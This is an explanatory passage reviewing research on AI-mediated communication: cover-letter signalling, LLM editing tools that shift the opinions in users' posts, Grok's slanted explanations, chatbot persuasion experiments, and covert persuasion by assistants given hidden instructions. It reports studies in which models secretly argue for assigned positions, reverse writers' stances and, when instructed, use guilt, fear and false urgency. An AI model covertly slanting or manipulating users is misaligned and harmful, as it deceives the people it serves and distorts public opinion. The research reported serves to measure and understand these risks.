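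Suppose ten people apply for three places, and three of them are able and seven are weak. A place is worth 2 to whoever gets it. The time and effort of writing a letter tailored to the job amount to 1 for an able applicant and 3 for a weak one. If the employer picks applicants who write letters, an able applicant gains 2 − 1 = 1 by writing, and a weak one would lose 3 − 2 = 1. So only the able applicants write, and the employer fills all three places with them without testing anyone.

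Suppose AI cuts both costs to 0.1. All ten applicants now find it worthwhile to send a tailored letter, so the employer learns nothing from the letters. If the employer then picks at random, on average fewer than one of the three people hired will be able. Yet as long as a missing letter counts against an applicant, each applicant still does better by writing, because a letter costs 0.1 and gives a 30% chance of a job worth 2.

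The employer and the able applicants lose, but the weak applicants gain. Each applicant can now expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5, down from 1 for the able and up from 0 for the weak. The combined total for the ten applicants rises from 3 to 5 because the old letters took a lot of effort. The example also assumes that letters are hard to write for the people who would be bad at the job. If an applicant finds them hard because English is their third language, the old system was rejecting them for the wrong reason, and making letters easy to write removes that unfairness.

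The signal can survive a lower cost of writing, but it fails when the cost falls below 2 for both groups. If AI had cut the cost to 0.1 for able applicants and to 2.5 for weak ones, only the able would write, and they would keep nearly the whole value of the place. Readers can also switch to a signal that is harder to fake. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after an AI letter tool arrived on one freelancing platform, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52% and employers turned to work histories. Friends reading an apology or a promise may have no such record to consult.

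### How LLMs change the opinions in posts

An AI editing tool may change the opinion a writer expresses. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect in nine LLMs from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models wrote social media posts from arguments found online and "improved" existing Twitter posts, much as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years until the company dropped it in 2026. The material covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. Each model had instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

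Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with posts already labelled for or against, and the researchers took a weighted average of the scores. The bias of an edit is the new text's score minus the original's. One writer guessed that wanting a better world "makes me ugly" and added a feminist hashtag, and the post scored 0.70. A Llama model rewrote this as a post by someone "unapologetically beautiful" and proud to stand up for equality, and the new version scored 0.97.

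Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, shifted posts significantly on every topic, towards "in favour" on all except atheism. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, apart from a few combinations of model and topic with no clear bias. A model's bias in editing correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinion it gave when asked directly. On atheism, the models gave favourable answers when asked but made posts more religious when editing them. Testing a chatbot's stated opinions is therefore a poor substitute for testing how it edits.

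These scores measure how confident a classifier is that a text supports one side, rather than exactly how strong the opinion is. Polishing a post might make it easier to classify, which would raise the score of a supportive post and lower that of an opposing one even if the opinion stayed the same. But the sample was balanced, so those changes should roughly cancel, and a consistent shift in one direction needs another explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues also told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, and its biases shifted as expected. However, no human readers rated the posts, and the combined classifiers agreed with the labels on the original Twitter posts only about 87% of the time.

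The main estimates leave out edits that reversed the writer's position, on the assumption that few users would publish them. Gemma 3 12B reversed 57% of the posts that rejected concern about climate change and 61% of the posts against feminism. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, reversed 15% and 19%. Some of these reversals look like missed sarcasm. For example, one user who called climate change a hoax mocked the UN over ice cracking in summer, and a Ministral model rewrote the post as a sincere warning. Including the reversals in the estimates did not change the overall pattern.

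### The invisible neighbour

To work out what such edits could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has a starting opinion between 0 and 1. In every round they form a new opinion by averaging that starting opinion with what they see from the people they follow. With AI editing, the rule is:

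xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person *i*'s opinion in round *t*, and λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on their starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of *i*'s attention that goes to person *j*, and each person's shares add to 1. The function *f* is the AI's edit, which turns the opinion *j* holds into the one *j*'s readers see. Without AI, *f* changes nothing and the rule reduces to the original model.

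In the simplest version the edit pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed value ν, the AI's neutral point:

f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

The AI leaves an opinion already at ν unchanged and pulls other opinions toward ν more strongly when *m* is smaller. With this edit included in the rule, each new opinion is a weighted average of the person's starting opinion, with weight λ, the true opinions of the people they follow, with weight m(1 − λ), and ν, with weight (1 − m)(1 − λ). The AI therefore acts like an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone follows and whose opinion stays fixed at ν.

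In a population where everyone starts at 0.5 and has a stubbornness of 0.2, with *m* at 0.9 and ν at 0.8, the weights are 0.2 for the starting opinion, 0.72 for other people and 0.08 for the AI. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a shift of 0.03 that few writers would notice. After one round, everyone's opinion is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. They base their next posts on this new opinion, and the AI edits those too.

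| Round | Opinion people hold | Opinion readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.578 |
| Equilibrium | 0.586 | 0.607 |

At equilibrium the opinion no longer changes, so x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.72x + 0.08 × 0.8. This gives 0.28x = 0.164, and x is about 0.586. The population has moved by 0.086, almost three times the effect of one edit. It stops there because people keep giving weight to their starting opinions. Since everyone holds the same opinion, other people's views drop out, and the result is an average of 0.5 and 0.8, with weights 0.2 and 0.08. The distance to equilibrium shrinks by 28% each round, so less than 4% of it is left after ten rounds.

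Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general version for populations in which everyone is equally stubborn and everyone's opinion carries the same total weight with others. The average opinion shifts by the average effect of one edit multiplied by (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)), which is 0.8 ÷ 0.28 = 2.86 here. With a stubbornness of 0.6, the multiplier is only 0.63, so the average opinion shifts by less than the average effect of one edit. If the AI's neutral point matches the average opinion people started with, the average doesn't shift, and the edits only bring people's views closer together.

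The people in the example agree at the start and at the end, so they have not become worse at coordinating. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that AI can temper disagreement and help people find common ground. But the group loses some control over which position it agrees on. If it decides by majority, an evenly balanced question can tip towards the side the editing tool favours, even though no one has heard a new argument.

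The researchers also ran simulations on real networks of who follows whom, including one from Twitter with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. They replaced the simple formula with edits estimated from Gemma's actual rewrites, and only some of the users adopted the AI. On abortion, with 40% of users starting out in favour, average opinion stayed on the opposing side without AI and moved towards support as more people used it. When 60% of users adopted it, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit.

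That is the top of the range, and it probably requires a population that is very easily swayed. In the simple formula, the multiplier cannot exceed (1 − λ) ÷ λ, which is 4 when stubbornness (λ) is 0.2 and 9 when it is 0.1. If the bias is small, even a large multiplier may produce only a small shift in opinion. The Friedkin-Johnsen model has held up in experiments with people, but these simulations did not measure whether anyone changes their mind after reading an edited post.

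### Grok's "Explain this post"

A platform can also mediate communication between writers and readers by explaining posts. X's "Explain this post" button asks its chatbot, Grok, for background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this feature on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, using X's published instructions. They requested an explanation of each post five times, and Grok gave three short claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another LLM, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

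For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported the post and 4% opposed it. Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

X's instructions include four guidelines on what makes a good answer, and Tsirtsis and colleagues removed each in turn. One asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points, and without it they found no statistically significant bias. Since they changed only that guideline, this is good evidence that one sentence written by the company caused most of the slant. It is more limited evidence about X as a whole, because the test used only 78 posts, all from 2016 and on a single issue. The researchers add that European law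 probably doesn't cover this kind of bias, since slanted wording is unlikely to count as one of the "systemic risks" that large platforms have to control.

### Testing the assumptions

The worked example assumes that AI edits every post. If only half of the people whom each person follows use it, the AI's weight falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and the population moves by 0.05 instead of 0.086. If a tenth use it, the population moves by about 0.012. Each additional user therefore adds less to the shift than the one before. In a further simulation, Tsirtsis and colleagues made people less likely to use AI the more opinionated they became. This moved the average opinion further in the AI's direction.

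The example also assumes that the AI's neutral point never changes. Models from different companies did lean in similar directions when editing, perhaps because their makers train them on much the same internet text. This similarity makes a lasting common bias more plausible. But companies replace their models often, and a line in the instructions can change which way a model leans. On abortion, the editing models moved posts towards support, while Grok's explanations favoured opponents. If half of the edits pulled towards 0.8 and half towards 0.2 with equal strength, the average in the example would stay at 0.5.

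Finally, readers in the model take every post at face value. A reader who knew the formula could undo the edit exactly. For example, a post that reads as 0.53 must have started as (0.53 − 0.08) ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. If everyone did this, the shift would vanish. But as with the word "clearly", readers can't make this correction if they can't tell which posts an AI has edited, or if posts for and against feminism both come out in favour. The origin of a phrase also becomes harder to trace once people start repeating it themselves. In the conceptual paper *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) call this the laundering of provenance and argue that it weakens the vigilance people normally apply to what they are told.

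Readers who can't correct individual posts may give less weight to all of them. In the model, if people respond to AI editing by raising their stubbornness from 0.2 to 0.5, the shift in opinion falls from 0.086 to 0.027. But they also learn less from unedited posts, and if the same caution extends to promises, Ana will stop believing Ben. Once her trust in him drops below 0.75, she takes the shift.

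## Persuasion experiments in paid conversations and in ordinary use

The model of edited opinions assumes that people's views move towards what they read. Researchers have tested this assumption in some very large experiments, in which a chatbot argues for a political position and volunteers report their views before and after. The chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements and champion debaters. But in almost all of these experiments, researchers paid the volunteers to have the argument. When one team instead hid the argument inside an assistant that people were using for everyday tasks, the effect was about 90% smaller.

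### One conversation with a chatbot

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people in the treatment group, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two turns and keep their fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

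In the average condition, the chatbots moved people 9.4 points on that scale towards the assigned position. Part of the effect came from the conversation itself. People who only read a 200-word argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved 6 or 7 points, roughly 3 points less than people who talked with the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

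Opinions about famous politicians are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a chatbot that backed one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary *Nature* published alongside the paper. They exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay polite and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Support for the candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate, and larger when the chatbot discussed policy rather than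 personality. It was more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, about which most voters probably had less settled views.

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising usually changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. Comparing that with a chatbot's effect in a different experiment is risky, because the participants and questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore tested chatbots and a campaign video side by side, in two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The chatbots argued about a $15 federal minimum wage and about cheaper in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. They raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30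 to 60 seconds. For arguments against the higher minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the video. The 5.9 figure is weaker evidence, because a technical fault showed viewers a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers adjusted an estimate from an earlier study.

The chatbots also had more time to persuade people. A typical conversation in the first experiment included over 600 words from the chatbot, so the result shows that a conversation persuades more than a short advertisement, but doesn't establish that software persuades better than people. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the share of supporters by 18.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 11.8.

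All four models in that second experiment moved people further towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. If the models caused this difference, opinion across a population could shift towards the liberal position even if equal numbers of chatbots argued for each side. But each chatbot argued against its partner's existing view, so only people who started on the conservative side heard the liberal arguments, and they may have been easier to persuade.

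### Why a flood of facts persuades

Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to the individual, a common fear, made them only slightly more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They tried several methods, including training models on participants' age, politics and stated reasons. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Model size mattered more, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build the model adding about 1.6 points.

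The later training that a company gives a model mattered even more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers predicted for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. The companion chatbot's sad farewell came from the same kind of selection, but for return visits rather than changed opinions. The method added 2.3 points to the open models' original effect of 7.3 points. It also made a small Llama model, which anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

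The chatbot's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave it one of eight instructions at random. The most successful, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experiences) both did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, despite their good reputation among campaigners.

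The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among models that companies had already trained for public use.

The chatbots' claims became less accurate as the chatbots became more persuasive. An AI system with web search judged 81% of the 466,769 claims to be accurate, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points if they started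 out opposed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

False claims do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, more of its claims were inaccurate, but it did not persuade people any better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the paper's authors, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Chatbots may make inaccurate claims because they run out of good ones when they have to produce two dozen in nine minutes. Rand noted in a report by AIhub that even accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as the campaign bot did with its one-sided facts about tax.

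The instruction to use facts does not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le gave their chatbots the same instruction and found no overall benefit. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had an AI system rate the use of ten strategies in 4,790 conversations. Prominent use of sources and numbers had no clear relationship with attitude change, whereas suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with larger changes. These are correlations, and a chatbot may well suggest an action because the person has already been persuaded. The two teams also measured different things, since a conversation can contain many checkable claims without citing a source. Information density is the best available explanation of why chatbots persuade,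 but it has been tested mostly by one group of researchers.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower chatbot

If persuasion depends on density, a person who types at normal speed should lose to a chatbot however good their arguments are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Each participant talked by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy questions. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific users to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the questions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

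The table gives the average shift each group achieved on the 0–100 scale, compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific users | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the questions | 6.9 | 5.9 |
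| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two further 4-hour sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, their messages were 19% longer and their conversations contained 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by about 1 point, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

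The researchers then made the AI's replies shorter and slower. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds. When they limited its replies to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. Conversations with the slower AI lasted as many turns as before, so people leaving early does not explain the lost lead.

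The amount of information did fall, from about 37 checkable claims per AI conversation to about 12. People rated the restricted version much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood fell by roughly half as much, and they found the restricted version more human. Across all the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

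This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage comes from volume, though some questions about the mechanism remain. The researchers changed length and speed together, so their effects can't be separated. They also didn't randomly vary the number of claims, and a 55-word reply has less room for other content as well as for claims. Extra claims might each add a little persuasion, make it more likely that one of them suits the listener, or give the impression of a strong case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

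The chat format also suited the AI. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Canvassers normally work face to face, where their voice and manner help them persuade. The participants did not know the persuaders, so the results may not apply to a friend, a doctor or anyone else people already trust.

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking with the AI and about 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The sums were small, but the donations show that the AI could change what people did as well as their answers on a rating scale.

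When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. A campaign that relied on chatbots would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote, or keep reaching them.

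### Guilt, fear and pressure

Out-arguing someone is not in itself manipulation, but giving them more claims than they have time to check could weaken their reasoning. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

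Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulative tactics more directly, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Two groups discussed public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to use tactics such as guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency. For the other, they gave it no such instructions and told it not to deceive. A third group only read one-sided information cards.

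The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two versions changed policy opinions about equally well, and both did better than the cards. Results in the other subjects were mixed. Instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences about investments and led more people to switch supplements, but made no clear difference to whether people switched investments. On health, the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences.

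Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear tended to produce less change, while those that disparaged other people or cast doubt on the person's surroundings tended to produce more. A model might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, so these correlations don't show that fear backfires. But they do mean that a developer cannot use a count of manipulative cues before release to predict how much a model will change people's minds. Gemini persuaded people about policy with few of these cues, so a low count does not show that a model is harmless. Results from one country also may not apply in another, since participants in India differed from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons.

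### Receiving a message and accepting it

Everyone in these experiments heard the argument because they were paid to. In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its effect on them. If 1% of voters talk with a campaign's chatbot and support among them rises by 5 percentage points, support in the whole electorate rises by 0.05 points.

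*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) examined both how persuasive chatbots are and how many people will talk with them. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots running on earlier Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos, both immediately and, in the first experiment, five weeks later. To find people who would talk with a chatbot outside an experiment, the researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. A second advertisement, which offered $1 for a conversation, reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed votes.

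The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising, but their assumptions favored the chatbot. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. If the video kept 14%, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The poor response to the advertisements is the more useful finding because it involved real people deciding whether to start a conversation.

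Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that long conversations full of information persuade best. They noted that it is unclear how many people would willingly have one outside a survey, and called this a "critical bottleneck".

A company that runs a popular assistant already has users, so it avoids the first part of the bottleneck, but it still needs them to bring up a suitable subject. If the assistant raises the subject unprompted, as xAI's Grok did in May 2025 with claims about South Africa, people notice. But users might trust a familiar assistant more than an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey, and they might hear its argument many times over several weeks. Paid experiments with a single conversation could therefore overstate or understate what such a company could do.

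### Eight weeks of covert argument

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant with web search, voice, file uploads and image generation. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another AI system could bring over a summary of their preferences. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant through paid tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

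In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. The other 1,738 used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, 632 of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI during a survey, and the rest were a control group. All participants were paid $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subjects they liked.

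The assistant had secret instructions to mention UBI only if a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, and then to add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it connects with everyday worries about work and money. AI companies might also want to promote it.

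The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page for all three groups. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% of the covert group had been in at least one conversation where UBI came up. The assistant had raised it in about 3.4% of their conversations.

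| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about UBI | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |

The covert effect is close to the smallest the experiment could detect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD, and it counts as statistically significant because the researchers had planned a one-sided test. For the $1,500 policy, the interval runs from 1.6 points opposite to the intended direction to 3.7 points in it. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. The overt conversation had a clear effect, with an interval of about 17 to 25 points on the $1,500 policy.

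Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 SD on the people it reached. If the covert argument had reached everyone and worked equally well on all of them, its effect would have doubled, but the overt conversation's effect of 0.36 SD would still have been about five times as large. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often, but their views shifted no more than other people's.

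Each covert argument was weak, which fits the evidence on information density, since a sentence or two about UBI in a chat about household bills contains little information. Participants also had more time to forget the covert arguments. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect straight afterwards, but a participant might have heard the covert argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose chats offered an opening to bring up UBI within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the overt effect. This is suggestive at best, because those people differ from the rest in what they chose to talk about.

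Velez and colleagues also tested whether their assistant was just bad at persuading. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people on Prolific, open conversations about UBI shifted opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, so the models could persuade when they had someone's attention.

The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.11 and 0.13 SD. Their trust in the assistant and their actual use of it did not fall measurably. People in the overt conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated its chat about autumn. They still changed their minds, so recognising the persuasion did not protect them much.

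### What the field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues tested one policy and one cautious instruction. The effect would probably be smaller for most contested political subjects, because they come up less often. Abortion was the subject of 0.04% of conversations on their platform, immigration 0.3% and the war in Iran 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and another 4.5% for everyday money and work. Americans also have firmer opinions about abortion than about UBI. But an assistant could favour a brand, a treatment or a school without waiting for a related subject to come up, because people ask about these directly.

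In a smaller experiment on the same platform, during the third week and before the UBI study began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had instructions to present social media favourably to a random half of them, and it gave the others a balanced account. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 SD, about five times the covert effect on UBI, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. Participants had to raise the subject before the assistant slanted its answer, so this experiment is closer than the UBI one to the invented example of an assistant that secretly favoured a housing policy, and its result is more worrying.

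The same concern applies to people who ask an assistant for political advice. They have chosen the subject and want an answer, so the first step of persuasion is already complete. Such requests are rare, according to an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues, which covered American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, while 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in general. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a week would receive about 100,000 requests for a voting recommendation each week. None of these experiments measured how a slanted answer affects someone who has sincerely asked how to vote.

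The usual argument for taking a small effect seriously is that it adds up across many people. Among a billion users, one percentage point is 10 million people, but the experiment's interval would range from 16 million moving away from the side the assistant argued to 37 million moving toward it. The assistant also argued for UBI with some people and against it with others, depending on what they already thought. A company that wanted a particular result would have to argue one side to everyone, including many who already agreed and had less room to move. It would also leave evidence in every conversation, which outside auditors could look for by repeatedly asking the assistant the same questions. Even so, a real shift of one point could decide a close election, and the experiment does not rule one out.

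A determined company could also go beyond adding a paragraph of instructions. It could train the model to select persuasive replies, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did, or control the sources it draws on. Velez and colleagues tested neither method. They also cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, so they have no evidence on how long either kind of persuasion in their study lasted. Participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made some of them more wary.

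Finally, people may choose to talk with a chatbot that tries to persuade them. Someone thinking of giving to a charity might talk with its chatbot, or someone might ask a party's chatbot to make its case. The experiments with paid volunteers are a fairly good guide to what one such conversation can do, but they are little help in predicting how common these will be. The advertisements on Meta suggest that very few conversations will take place, at least when a stranger's chatbot invites people to talk about politics. Those who accept are also likely to follow politics closely and to hold views that are hard to change.

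## Experiments on writing with AI

A writing assistant supplies words that people send under their own names, whereas in most of the persuasion experiments a chatbot argued with people. Those supplied words may change what the writer believes, and they may mislead readers, who treat a message as evidence of who wrote it and how strongly that person feels.

### Assistants with an opinion

The first finding about people writing on a public issue came from an experiment with GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept with the tab key. Hidden instructions made the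 suggestions favorable to social media for about half of these people and critical of it for the others.

People who had the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. They still did most of the writing, typing 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepting only 11.5% whole. Haste explains part of the effect, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds but still clear among those who took four to six minutes. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each version of the assistant shifted opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations. Few people noticed the slant: 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

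Jakesch and colleagues had no reliable record of what people thought before they wrote. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the same researchers addressed this in a 2026 paper in *Science Advances*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the paper's two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, another read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and a control group had no help. On a five-point scale, the group with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side than the control group. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

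About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none, yet their opinions shifted too. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, many of those who accepted nothing probably opposed testing at first, which makes their shift harder to dismiss.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-4 shifted towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not shift. Warning people about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the effect, and neither did telling them afterwards. "Nothing helped," according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you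 write*. Live warnings did help in the study of harmful chatbot advice by Smith, Rogers and colleagues, perhaps because people saw them while reading the advice. Williams-Ceci wonders whether writers also need to see warnings alongside the suggestions.

The half-point effect on these writers is roughly equal to that of one open conversation about basic income in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, and nearly ten times that of their eight weeks of covert argument. The comparison is rough because the questions differed. A plausible reason the effect was larger than that of covert argument is that these writers spent several minutes making a case on the subject of the survey, instead of encountering it in passing.

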